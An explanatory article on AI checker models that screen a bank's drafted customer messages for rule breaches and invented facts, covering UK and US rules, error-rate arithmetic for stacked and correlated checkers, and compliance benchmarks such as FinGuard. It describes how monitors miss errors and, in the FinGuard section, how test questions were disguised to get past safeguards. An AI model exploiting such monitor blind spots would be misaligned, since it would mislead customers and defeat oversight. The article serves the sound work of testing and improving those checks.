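# Using AI models to check customer messages for rule breaches and invented facts before they are sent

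## What checker models do and what they must catch

A checker model is a program that examines text from a language model before a customer sees it, giving the firm a chance to correct faults. Banks, insurers and investment firms can use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft letters, chat replies or advice. The drafts read well even when they are wrong. A draft may quote an interest rate that the firm does not pay, or recommend a product that the customer should not hold. Such a message can amount to mis-selling, which means selling a product through misleading information or to someone it does not suit.

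The generator is the model that writes the draft. The checker is a separate model or program that looks for rule breaches and hallucinations, and a single sentence can be both. A rule breach violates a regulation or the firm's own written policy. A hallucination is a statement that is false or that the firm's records and documents do not support.

### One message, from question to record

Suppose a retired customer writes to her bank that she has £40,000, will need all of it in two years, and wants to know where to put it. The bank's software passes the question to the generator, normally together with material to draw on, such as the customer's record and the terms of the bank's products. The generator returns this draft:

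> Thank you for your message. For your £40,000 I recommend our Global Share Fund, which has always beaten cash. The value of investments can fall as well as rise, and you may get back less than you put in. If you would prefer a savings account, our Reward Saver pays a guaranteed 4.6% a year, and you can open it in the app today.

Under the account's terms, the 4.6% rate is variable and the bank charges a penalty on withdrawals. Without a checker, the reply goes out unchanged.

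*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checking system that IBM has run internally since late 2023, typically on thousands of requests a day. A central router sends each text to a set of detectors, small programs that each do one narrow task and all run at the same time. A policy manager collects their findings, then lets the text through, blocks it or masks part of it. Because the detectors don't decide what action to take, the same finding can lead to different outcomes. For example, a bank that copied the design could allow the word "guaranteed" in a letter about a fixed-rate bond but block it in a letter about a variable account.

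The usual choices for a draft customer message are to send it, rewrite it, block it or pass it to a person. For a rewrite, the software returns the draft to the generator with the checker's objection. It should then run the full check on the new version, because rewriting can introduce new errors.

Passing some drafts to a person requires triage, which means sorting drafts by risk to decide which ones a person must examine and how closely. IBM used its system this way on InstructLab, an open-source project in which outsiders submit examples for training language models. The checker marked possible violations of the project's code of conduct and held those submissions until someone on a team of about ten had looked at them. DeLuca and colleagues report that the team confirmed violations in 8.25% of more than 1,200 submissions. The same process applies to letters to savers, though these submissions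 were training examples. Human approval is a stricter design, in which no draft reaches a customer until a named person releases it.

The last step is to keep a record that lets the firm reconstruct a decision later. It should contain the question, the draft, the evidence the checker received, the verdict, the action taken and the text that was sent. US broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers and are overseen by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), already keep part of this for messages to wider audiences. FINRA's rule *2210. Communications with the Public* requires them to keep a copy of the message, its dates of use, and the name of any senior supervisor who approved it, with the date of approval.

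A firm can also run the same checker on a sample of last month's letters. This is a different job from checking messages before release, though vendors and researchers often use one name for both. Scoring a sample afterwards gives a rate, such as the share of letters with a wrong figure, which helps the firm decide whether a new version of the generator is better than the old one. It does not protect customers who have already received a bad letter. A fairly poor checker can still be useful for this job, because a firm that knows roughly how often the checker errs in each direction can correct the rate. That correction does not help before release, when each miss lets a bad message reach a customer and each false alarm delays a good one.

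Waiting time also limits which checkers a firm can use. In IBM's system, the slowest detector sets the delay, and DeLuca and colleagues put the average delay at about half a millisecond for a short prompt. A large language model is much slower because it generates its verdict word by word.

### Kinds of checker

The simplest checkers are fixed rules and word lists. A rule might flag every draft that contains "guaranteed", or every draft that mentions a fund without a risk warning. Such rules are cheap and give the same answer every time, but they match only words. The sample draft contains a good risk warning, so it passes the warning rule even though it recommends the wrong product. The "guaranteed" rule flags it, but would also flag an honest letter about a fixed-rate bond, and would miss a draft that used "locked in" instead.

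Small trained classifiers handle variation in wording better. A developer collects examples, people label them, and the classifier learns to sort new text into the same categories. IBM's detectors use BERT, an older and far smaller language model than those behind today's chatbots. One recognises health advice and sorted about 85% of the texts in a public test set correctly. A bank could train a similar classifier to recognise a personal recommendation to buy an investment. That would be useful for triage, since a recommendation triggers extra legal duties. But the classifier would work from the text alone, which doesn't establish whether the recommendation suits the customer.

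A groundedness check tests whether a given source text supports each claim in a draft. IBM's version uses the question and reply together to search a document collection for the most relevant passage. A small model then compares the reply with that passage and returns yes or no. To test it, DeLuca and colleagues asked 20 questions about each of 100 large companies, such as who the chief executive is, and took the reference answers from Wikipedia. The detector was right on 87.5% of the 2,000 items. These facts are about as easy to check as any, because each has one short answer, whereas the terms of a savings account have conditions and exceptions.

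A reply can also be supported by a document and still be false. *Judging AI with AI*, a primer from the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), separates faithfulness (the reply stays within the material supplied) from correctness (the reply is factually right). If the bank's rate sheet is a month out of date, a draft that matches it exactly can misinform the customer.

The most flexible checker is a general language model with written instructions, a method known as LLM-as-judge ("LLM" stands for large language model). The judge receives the draft and some criteria and returns a verdict. A judge can compare two replies and pick the better, or score a single reply; before release only the second form applies, because there is just one draft. For the savings sentence in the sample, a prompt could look like this:

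```
RULE: Do not call an interest rate "guaranteed" unless the
product terms fix that rate for the whole period.

DRAFT: "Our Reward Saver pays a guaranteed 4.6% a year."

EVIDENCE: Reward Saver terms: "Interest is 4.6% a year,
variable. We may change this rate at any time."

VERDICT: Apply only this rule and use only this evidence.
Quote the words in the draft that matter, give your reason
in one sentence, and end with one line that reads PASS,
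BREACH or EVIDENCE MISSING.
```

The right answer is BREACH, and the bank's software needs only the last line to act. The quotation and the reason help anyone who later has to work out why the bank stopped the letter.

The list of verdicts is kept short because a model judge can be unreliable on middle grades. LSEG had a judge grade the relevance of 100 chatbot replies from 1 to 3 and compared its grades with those of one expert. The judge matched the expert on 27 of the 30 replies the expert had marked completely irrelevant and 44 of the 53 marked highly relevant, but only 9 of the 17 in the middle. The primer recommends a clearer prompt or fewer grades. Its sensible rule of thumb is that if an expert cannot confidently tell a 2 from a 3, a model is unlikely to do better. The judge returns EVIDENCE MISSING when it has nothing to compare the draft with, so this verdict is not a middle grade.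 The draft should then go to a person.

A judge model checks a reply after the generator has written it and, as LSEG points out, may have access to only part of the data behind it, because financial firms restrict who and what can see confidential records. Such partial access may be common. Without the customer's file, a judge cannot assess advice to that customer, however capable it is. Even with full access, it may make the same mistakes as the generator.

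### Legal standards for a message

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets the general standard for what firms tell customers. Its *COBS 4.2 Fair, clear and not misleading communications* requires an investment firm to ensure that its communications are "fair, clear and not misleading", taking into account the nature of the client. For bank accounts and savings, the FCA's *BCOBS 2.2 The fair, clear and not misleading rule* requires a firm only to take reasonable steps to ensure that its communications are fair, clear and not misleading. The two halves of the sample draft therefore fall under different rulebooks. Both rulebooks give the same guidance on the words "guaranteed", "protected" and "secure". A firm should use them only if the word can fairly describe the product and the firm clearly and prominently gives all the information needed to make that description fair.

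The investment rulebook adds that a firm which took reasonable steps to comply does not face a damages claim under the main statute just because one message broke the rule. A firm might well cite a working checker and its records in its defence, though the rule does not define what steps are reasonable.

When a firm gives advice, it must also meet a suitability duty, which means it may recommend only products that fit the client's needs, means and tolerance for risk. The FCA's *COBS 9A Suitability (MiFID and insurance-based investment products provisions)* requires the firm to find out what the client knows about investing, what losses they can bear, what risk they will accept and, where relevant, how long they wish to hold the investment. The firm must not recommend anything if it lacks the required information or if none of its products are suitable. The FCA's *COBS 9.2 Assessing suitability*,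 a parallel rule for other business, requires firms to take reasonable steps to ensure that a recommendation is suitable.

These rules are about to change. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA CP26/10* (2026) describes the FCA's March 2026 proposal to merge the two suitability chapters. The FCA's *PS26/27* (2026), published on 2 December, contains final rules that make it easier to offer advice of limited scope. They take effect on 2 June 2027, according to Wraight's *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* (2026). According to the FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice*, a firm that gives such advice need only review what is relevant to the recommendation, which must still be suitable. A checker will therefore no longer be able to require the same completed fields before every recommendation, because the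 required fields will depend on the service the customer agreed to. The sample draft fails under both the current and the new rules, because the date on which the customer needs her money is relevant to any advice about where to put it.

In the US, FINRA's Rule 2210 sets more detailed content standards. A broker-dealer's messages must be fair and balanced and give a sound basis for evaluating the facts. The firm may not omit a material fact if that would make the message misleading in context. It also may not make false, exaggerated or promissory statements, or imply that past performance will recur. The rule bans most predictions of performance. In October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a new exception for projections and target returns, but only for investors with the resources and expertise to evaluate them (Almazora, 2026, *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA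 performance projections rule*). The other content standards did not change.

Rule 2210 also generally requires a qualified supervisor to approve a text before first use if it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A text that goes to 25 or fewer counts as correspondence and falls under separate rules on supervision and review. Messages generated from one template for thousands of customers will usually need approval before first use, while a one-off chat reply will not.

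Nearly all of these are standards that require judgment. Whether a sentence misleads, for example, depends on who reads it and what surrounds it, so a program can't check for it the way it can match a number. The firm first has to write narrower policies for the checker to apply, like the single rule in the judge prompt above. A draft can satisfy all of these policies and still break the standard they are based on.

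### Four defects that need different evidence

The sample draft is four sentences long and has four things wrong with it.

| Defect | Where it lies | Evidence needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable advice | The share fund, for money needed in two years | The customer's record and the fund's risk level |
| Misleading claim | "has always beaten cash" | Past returns of the fund and of cash, and a rule about implied promises |
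| False fact | "guaranteed 4.6%" | The account's terms |
| Missing disclosure | Nowhere in the text | A list of what the bank must disclose about this account |

The false fact is the easiest to catch. A groundedness check with access to the account's terms should detect that they contradict the word "guaranteed". But a check that only compares figures will pass the sentence, because 4.6% appears in both the message and the terms.

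A groundedness check is poorly suited to catching unsuitable advice. "I recommend our Global Share Fund" is not a factual claim, so no document contradicts it. The checker can find the fault only by comparing the recommendation with the customer's circumstances. In this example, she is retired and needs all the money in two years, but share prices can fall a long way in that time and stay down. If her file has no entry for risk tolerance, the draft is still a breach, because a bank is not allowed to recommend any investment without that information. The checker therefore has to stop the message when that field is empty, even though most software would not flag it.

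If the fund fell behind cash in even one year, the claim about cash is false, and a checker can show this from a table of returns. But if the fund did beat cash in every year since its launch, the claim is true and fully grounded, yet it could still mislead a retired saver into expecting two more such years. Detecting that means assessing the impression the sentence gives, which only a judge model or a person can attempt.

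The missing disclosure gives the checker no sentence to compare with the account's terms, so it has to start from the terms and find what the draft leaves out. It also has to pick out the terms that matter, because no reply can repeat them all. The withdrawal penalty matters a great deal to this customer because she has said she will take the money out. If the bank's search software never retrieved the page with the penalty on it, and the checker works from the same documents as the generator, the checker cannot notice that the penalty is missing.

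### Counting hits and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a checker works. The catch rate is the share of bad drafts that it flags; researchers also call this recall or sensitivity. The false alarm rate is the share of good drafts that it flags. Take an invented month in which a bank's generator writes 1,000 drafts and 50 of them are bad:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
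| Good drafts | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false alarm rate is 95 out of 950, or 10%. A third figure, precision, is the share of flags that are right: 40 out of 135, or about 30%. Many papers combine catch rate and precision in a single score, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate)

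F1 is about 43% here. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a checker cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

F1 depends on how common bad drafts are in the test, which is a weakness when choosing a checker from published scores. If the same checker is tested on 500 bad drafts and 500 good ones, it flags 400 of the bad and 50 of the good at the same two rates. Precision rises to 89% and F1 to 84%, even though the checker has not changed.

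On IBM's test set, a detector for text about self-harm had a catch rate of 96.9%, a false alarm rate of 2% and an F1 of 96.5%. On the background passages that people submitted to InstructLab, it caught every case and its false alarm rate fell to 0.24%, but its F1 dropped to 54.6%. These figures imply that only one or two passages in a thousand concerned self-harm. With so few real cases, even a 0.24% false alarm rate produces more wrong flags than right ones. The perfect catch rate was also probably measured on only a handful of passages.

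All these measures also depend on what counts as one catch. If a checker flags only the word "guaranteed" in the sample draft, it has caught one of the four defects, but a count by draft records a success. The generator then changes "guaranteed" to "variable", the new version passes, and the customer receives a letter that still contains the share fund recommendation and the boast about cash, and still leaves out the penalty.

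## The arithmetic of adding a second check

The benefit of a checker depends on how often the generator makes errors, what share of them the checker catches, and how many good drafts it stops by mistake. A bank that runs two checkers also needs to know how often both miss the same bad draft. This rate is harder to measure, and if it is high, the second checker can lose most of its benefit.

### One checker

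Suppose a generator writes 10,000 drafts in a month and 200 of them (2%) are bad. A checker with a catch rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 5% flags 170 of the bad drafts and misses 30. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 good drafts, so about 26% of its 660 flags are correct.

If staff correct every bad draft that is flagged, the share of sent messages that are bad falls from 2% to 0.3%. But staff read nearly three good drafts for every bad one they find, which may make them less attentive.

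The 85% catch rate is the figure most open to doubt, because the vendor may have measured it on errors planted in test letters, and the bank needs the rate for errors its own generator makes. If the checker catches only 60% of those, 80 bad drafts get through instead of 30. The difference would be hard to notice in the daily figures, because the number of flags drops only from 660 to 610.

### Two checkers that miss the same drafts

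The bank now adds a second checker with the same two rates and holds a draft if either checker flags it. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls this the OR rule. Doctors use it when they combine two tests for one disease.

Each checker has a miss rate, q, of 0.15. If the two miss drafts independently, both miss a given bad draft with probability q², or 2.25%, so about 4 or 5 of the 200 bad drafts get through.

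To allow for dependence, score each checker 1 on a bad draft that it misses and 0 on one that it catches. Each score has mean q and variance q(1 − q). The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both checkers miss, minus q². Their correlation, φ, is that covariance divided by q(1 − q). Rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

P(both miss) = q² + φq(1 − q)

The checkers' misses are independent at φ = 0 and identical at φ = 1, where the second checker is useless. At φ = 0.5 the joint miss rate is 0.0225 + 0.0638, or about 8.6%, so about 17 bad drafts reach customers. If the checkers have different miss rates, the first term is the product of the two rates and the second is the covariance of the misses, as in the formulas for paired medical tests in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*.

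The second checker can help only with the 30 drafts that the first missed, and looking at those alone gives the same result. At φ = 0.5 it catches 42.5% of them, half its usual 85%. In general, its catch rate on these drafts is its usual rate multiplied by (1 − φ). *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* likewise warns that when two tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among patients who tested negative on the first.

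The value 0.5 is only an illustration. According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, independence is tenable only when two tests rest on different biology, such as a visual examination of tissue and a genetic test. For customer messages, the nearest equivalent is different evidence. Two judge models that read the same retrieved pages share much more with each other than either does with a program that looks up the interest rate in the product database. The correlation can even be negative if each checker catches what the other tends to miss. If each misses 15% of bad drafts, the correlation can be as low as about −0.18, at which point no bad draft gets past both. This is a reason to pair a groundedness check with a checklist of required disclosures before adding a second copy of either.

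The second checker also raises false alarms. If f is each checker's false alarm rate, the chance that at least one checker flags a good draft is 2f − f² − φf(1 − f). The table uses the same φ for good and bad drafts, and also covers holding a draft only if both checkers flag it.

| Arrangement | Bad drafts sent | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 30 | 490 | 26% |
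| Either can hold a draft, φ = 0 | 4 or 5 | 956 | 17% |
| Either can hold a draft, φ = 0.5 | 17 | 723 | 20% |
| Both must object, φ = 0 | 56 | 25 | 86% |
| Both must object, φ = 0.5 | 43 | 257 | 38% |

Under the OR rule, the second checker adds about 18 false alarms for each extra bad draft it catches, compared with about three per catch for the first checker. The ratio is 18 at either value of φ because correlation reduces the extra catches and the extra false alarms in the same proportion. This assumes that the checkers' correlation is the same on bad drafts as on good ones. If they tend to miss the same bad drafts but flag different good ones, the ratio roughly doubles, to about 37 false alarms per extra catch.

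Requiring both checkers to object adds little checking, since the second has to run only on the first one's 660 flags. It removes most or about half of the false alarms, depending on φ. But it can't catch any of the 30 drafts that the first checker missed, and it releases some that the first had caught.

All of this also applies when the second checker is a person. A reviewer who sees the model's verdict before reading the draft is unlikely to judge the draft independently.

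### Three, four or five checkers

Adding more checkers of the same kind soon stops helping. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives each bad draft its own probability of fooling a checker, near 0 for glaring errors and near 1 for some subtle ones. The bad drafts that pass the first check are mostly those likely to fool a checker, so each later checker faces a harder set than the one before.

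Han's main version draws these probabilities from a beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. The average miss rate is a/(a + b) and the correlation is 1/(a + b + 1). For the bank's figures, with φ = 0.5, this makes a = 0.15 and b = 0.85. The probability that k checkers all miss is then the product of the terms (a + j)/(a + b + j) for j from 0 to k − 1. Applied to the 200 bad drafts, and in the same way to the 9,800 good ones, it gives:

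| Checkers | Bad drafts sent, φ = 0 | Bad drafts sent, φ = 0.5 | False alarms, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 490 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 17 | 723 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 12 | 874 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 10 | 986 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 8 | 1,074 |

The fifth checker stops only 17% of the bad drafts that reach it. In Han's own example, half the answers start out wrong, each check misses 30% of the wrong ones, and the correlation between checks is 0.3. After five checks, the independence formula gives 0.2% of released answers as wrong. With the correlation included, the model gives 4.7%, about twenty times as many.

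All checkers of a given kind may miss some of the same errors. In the savings letter, if the bank's search software never retrieves the page with the withdrawal penalty, every checker that relies on the retrieved pages will miss the omission. If 10 of the 200 bad drafts are like this, adding more such checkers can't reduce the number missed below 10. Han advises changing the model family or the source of evidence instead of adding checks, and the arithmetic supports this. The exact figures for the third, fourth and fifth checkers are less reliable because the calculation treats all checkers as interchangeable.

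A bank can estimate φ by running both checkers on a set of known bad drafts and counting how many both miss. Han stresses that the drafts must contain the generator's own errors, since a checker may do well on other errors and still miss some of these. At a 2% error rate, someone has to read about 10,000 drafts to find 200 bad ones. Even then, if the true φ is 0.5, the number both miss could vary by chance from about 10 to 25, giving estimates of φ from 0.2 to 0.8.

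The overlap between two checkers' flags can be used to estimate how many bad drafts both missed without reading released drafts, but the estimate is too low when the checkers tend to miss the same ones. At φ = 0.5, staff who read all the flagged drafts will find about 157 bad drafts that both checkers caught, 13 that only the first caught and 13 that only the second caught. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish in a lake they haven't seen. Applied here, the method gives 13 × 13 ÷ 157, or about one bad draft missed by both, when the true number is 17. The method assumes the checkers miss drafts independently, so its estimate falls as they miss more of the same drafts.

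### Counting votes

A firm might instead run a panel of checkers and follow the majority. The idea goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which holds that if voters are right more often than not and vote independently, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the panel grows. With three independent checkers at the bank's rates, a majority rule would let 12 bad drafts through and raise 71 false alarms, both fewer than with a single checker. If the checkers' errors are correlated at φ = 0.5, Han's model gives 27 bad drafts and 420 false alarms, so the bank would pay for three checkers and do little better than with one.

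A standard formula expresses the loss as a number of votes. Suppose each of n judges has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The sum of the errors has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², so their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average error of m independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives:

effective number of votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

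If the correlation between judges' errors (ρ) is 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 independent votes and nine are worth 1.8. No panel can reach 2 at that correlation, because the formula levels off at 1/ρ. Survey statisticians use the same formula for people sampled in clusters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to a panel of nine leading models and found that they were worth about two votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new prompt for the same model added less than a model from another developer. The panel still did better than any single judge in it.

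The formula describes an average, so it suits panels that vote. If any one checker can hold a draft, the system's miss rate is the joint miss rate (how often all the checkers miss the same problem), which the formula does not give.

### When the pattern of votes matters more than the count

Dependence can also make a majority point the wrong way. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, borrow a model that physicists built for magnets. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j calls a draft bad and 0 if not. Given the truth about the draft, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to:

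exp( Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ )

The first sum runs over judges and the second over pairs of judges. Each h is one judge's own tendency to object, and each W is the tendency of two judges to object together. Both h and W can differ between good and bad drafts. If the W values don't differ, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence between judges. If they do, the best rule also depends on which pairs of judges agree.

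Balasubramanian and colleagues work through a case with three judges in which good and bad drafts are equally common. Judge 1 passes a draft, and judges 2 and 3 flag it, so a majority vote labels it bad. A method that uses each judge's exact error rates but assumes independence gives a 96.8% probability that the draft is bad. Under the statistical model that generated the votes, the probability is 3.8%, because judges 2 and 3 both flag a bad draft about 3 times in 10,000 but both flag a good one about 95 times in 10,000.

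The numbers are contrived, since Judge 3 objects to 98% of good drafts and no bank would keep such a checker. But the paper also proves a result for judges that are all better than chance and sometimes shift together towards the wrong answer on a bad draft. A method that assumes independence then keeps making a fixed share of errors however many judges are added. The best possible rule makes almost none as the panel grows, but it requires knowing how the judges depend on one another.

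On real data, the paper compared the methods with ten judge models and three tasks. The Ising method learned the dependence from the votes alone, without human labels. The table shows the share of cases each method got right:

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted majority | Ising model with separate pair terms for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
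| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is a news summary factually correct? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.1% |

The last task is the closest to a groundedness check, and a simple majority did barely better than chance on it. According to the conference poster by Balasubramanian and colleagues, judges from the same developer were more strongly coupled than judges from different developers in eight of nine comparisons.

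A bank would find these gains hard to reproduce. About half of the summaries in the test were wrong, so the test provided plenty of errors to learn from. A sample of 1,000 of the bank's drafts would contain only about 20 bad ones, far too few to learn how each of the 45 possible pairs of ten judges behaves on bad drafts. Accuracy is also a poor measure when errors are this rare, because a panel that passed every draft would be right 98% of the time.

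### From the flag rate back to the breach rate

A correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for disease screening in 1978 can turn an imperfect checker's flag rate into an estimate of the breach rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

Let p be the share of drafts that the checker flags, s its catch rate, f its false alarm rate and θ the true share of bad drafts. Flags come either from bad drafts that the checker catches or from good ones that it flags by mistake, so p = sθ + f(1 − θ). Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, solve this for θ, which gives:

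θ = (p − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the example, the checker flags 660 of 10,000 drafts, or 6.6%. Subtracting 5% leaves 1.6%, and dividing by 0.80 gives back the true rate of 2%.

The correction is only as accurate as the two rates used to calculate it. If the checker catches 60% of the generator's errors, the flag rate is 6.1%. A bank that still assumes it catches 85% will calculate a breach rate of about 1.4% and conclude that about 21 bad drafts got through, when the actual number is 80.

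An error in the false alarm rate distorts the estimated breach rate even more when breaches are rare, because most flags are then false. If the bank assumes that 5% of good drafts are flagged and the true figure is 4%, it will estimate a breach rate of 0.8%. If the true figure is 6%, it will estimate 3.2%. Measuring the false alarm rate on 500 good drafts leaves a margin of error of nearly two percentage points either way, so the estimated breach rate could be anywhere from zero to about 4%. The bank would need to label many more than 500 good drafts to get a useful estimate.

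When p is smaller than f, the formula gives a negative breach rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a study that used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model had a catch rate of 87.1% and a false alarm rate of 3.2%. To avoid negative estimates, the study set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the model found fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. The correction also assumes that both rates stayed the same across 65,704 pairs.

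*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when s is not much larger than f, because it then divides by a number near zero. A bank that measures the two rates on drafts from one generator and reuses them for the next assumes that the checker behaves the same way on both. A better generator may well make subtler errors, which would lower s without anyone noticing.

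The correction cannot work if the checker never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, used simulated conversations to study an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic gate failed none, but human review confirmed 23 defects. This was mainly because the gate responded only to crashes and a few hard-coded tests. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge model recorded a suspected bug in 125, but the gate ignored those records. The catch rate in the formula therefore has to be the share of faulty messages that the whole system holds back.

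### Triage with a guarantee

The two-checker arrangements treat every verdict alike, but a judge's confidence can vary from one verdict to the next. A bank could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to a person. In *Trust or Escalate*, a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) show how to choose the cut-off so that the confident verdicts come with a guarantee.

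The method starts with a sample of cases, typically 500, that people have labelled. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence score on each. The user picks α, the tolerable rate of disagreement with people, and δ, the risk that the guarantee fails. The software starts with a very strict confidence cut-off, such as 0.999. It counts how often the judge disagrees with people among the cases above the cut-off, and uses the binomial distribution to work out the highest true disagreement rate that is still plausible given that count. If this upper bound is no more than α, the software lowers the cut-off a little and repeats. It keeps the last cut-off before the bound goes over α.

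The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the judge will agree with people on at least a share 1 − α of new cases above the cut-off. It does not set a minimum number of cases above the cut-off, so a judge with useless confidence scores would still meet it by sending nearly every case to people.

Accurate confidence scores therefore matter a great deal, but models tend to be overconfident. One remedy is to prompt the judge several times, each time with a few examples of one human annotator's choices, and average the answers. In one test with GPT-4-turbo, this cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement with humans from about 22 percentage points to under 10. Starting with a small model and moving to a larger one only when the small one is unsure also saves money.

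In the experiments, the judges had to pick the better of two texts. Each row below covers 1,000 random splits of the data, with δ set at 10%:

| Test | Target agreement with people | Share of cases the judges decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of online posts | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot replies | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot replies, with a cut-off set on other chatbots | 85% | 55.4% | 91.0% |

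GPT-4-turbo never met the target in the first two tests when it had to decide every case. Taking its confidence scores at face value met the target in 42% of runs on summaries and 0.1% of runs on chatbot replies. People also agreed less with each other on the cases the AI judges declined to decide, so the method sent human reviewers the harder cases.

Those results come from older models, but the mathematics applies to any judge. The harder problem for a bank is that breaches are rare. If 2% of drafts are bad, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 98% of the time. It would meet a 95% agreement target without catching a single breach, and a sample of 500 drafts would include only about ten bad ones with which to detect the problem.

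A bank would do better to limit the share of bad drafts among those it releases unread. Suppose it wants that share to be at most 0.5%, with δ at 10%. It then needs to label 460 drafts above the cut-off and find none bad, or nearly 780 if one is bad. The checker in the 10,000-draft example meets this limit, since 0.32% of the drafts it passes are bad. Even so, a sample of 460 would contain at least one bad draft about three times in four, and the bank would have to label more. The bank could also test the miss rate. To show that the checker misses no more than 5% of bad drafts, it would need at least 45 bad drafts with no misses, and it would have to read about 2,250 drafts to find them.

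The guarantee is also an average over all drafts. A judge could stay within the 0.5% limit while getting most letters about one product wrong, if that product made up a small part of the mail.

Finally, the guarantee depends on new cases coming from the same population as the labelled ones. The test with other chatbots is encouraging, but it changed only who wrote the replies, not the subject or the standard for a good answer. A bank changes both when it launches an account with new withdrawal terms. The FCA's rules on narrower advice will change the standard again in June 2027. A draft that people labelled a breach in May because the customer's file lacked a field might be acceptable a month later. The bank would have to label new cases before relying on the cut-off again.

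## Tests of how well checkers find rule breaches

The calculations above assumed a catch rate and a false alarm rate for the checker. Researchers have published tests of how well checkers find rule breaches, but most differ from a bank's task in important ways. Some score the customer's question instead of the firm's reply. In others, the typical breach is helping with a crime such as money laundering, whereas a bank checking its own letters worries more about misleading a saver.

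### From rulebook to test

A rulebook rarely includes examples of letters that break it, so researchers have to write them. They first extract the duty from the rule. In the FCA's guidance on the word "guaranteed", the duty is to use the word only where it fairly describes the product. They then turn the duty into a category, such as misleading marketing, or into a single question, such as "Does the draft call a variable rate guaranteed?" Next they write examples that break the rule and similar ones that keep it. A letter promising a "guaranteed" rate on a variable account needs to be paired with one about a fixed-rate bond, because otherwise a checker that only searched for the word would get full marks. Finally, experts label each example.

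In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba Cloud collected 3,120 public documents from Chinese financial regulators and used a large language model, Qwen3.5-397B, to extract the prohibited behaviours. Software grouped similar behaviours, then three senior financial experts sorted out the overlaps and added subcategories that were missing from the software's groups. The final list has 11 categories and 35 subcategories, ranging from forged loan documents to misleading marketing.

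The same language model wrote questions that a rule-breaking user might ask a chatbot. It then disguised them, for example by adding jargon or by having the user pose as a compliance officer. It also paired each question with a similar but harmless one, such as how to spot fabricated financial statements instead of how to fabricate them. Other models, including four without their safety training, wrote about 1.46 million replies, and a panel of Qwen models labelled the replies by majority vote.

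For the benchmark, Dou and colleagues set aside 1,050 question-and-reply pairs, 30 for each subcategory. Three experts checked the labels. Their initial agreement was 86.9%, though seeing the models' labels before giving their own probably raised it. After discussion, they changed 108 labels and dropped 30 pairs on which they still disagreed, leaving 1,020. Dropping the disputed pairs makes the test cleaner, but a bank would still have to handle letters that its compliance staff disagree about.

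### FinGuard's score and what it measures

FinGuard is also the name of the checker that Dou and colleagues trained from a small open model, Qwen3-8B. They first used supervised fine-tuning on 495,590 labelled examples to train the model to give a verdict and name the subcategory. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. The model wrote questions meant to be either safe or in breach, then classified them. It received a point for each classification that matched the intended label. The reward for writing questions was highest when the model classified them correctly about half the time, which kept the questions difficult. This stage covered only questions, because there was no reliable way to label new replies automatically.

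The table shows F1 on the benchmark. The last row is the score a checker would get by flagging everything.

| Checker | Questions | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | 90.2% | 85.4% |
| FinGuard after the first stage only | 84.1% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 35.5% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose setting | 11.2% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78.7% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, FinGuard's starting point | 16.7% | 22.9% |
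| Flag everything | 84.4% | 47.2% |

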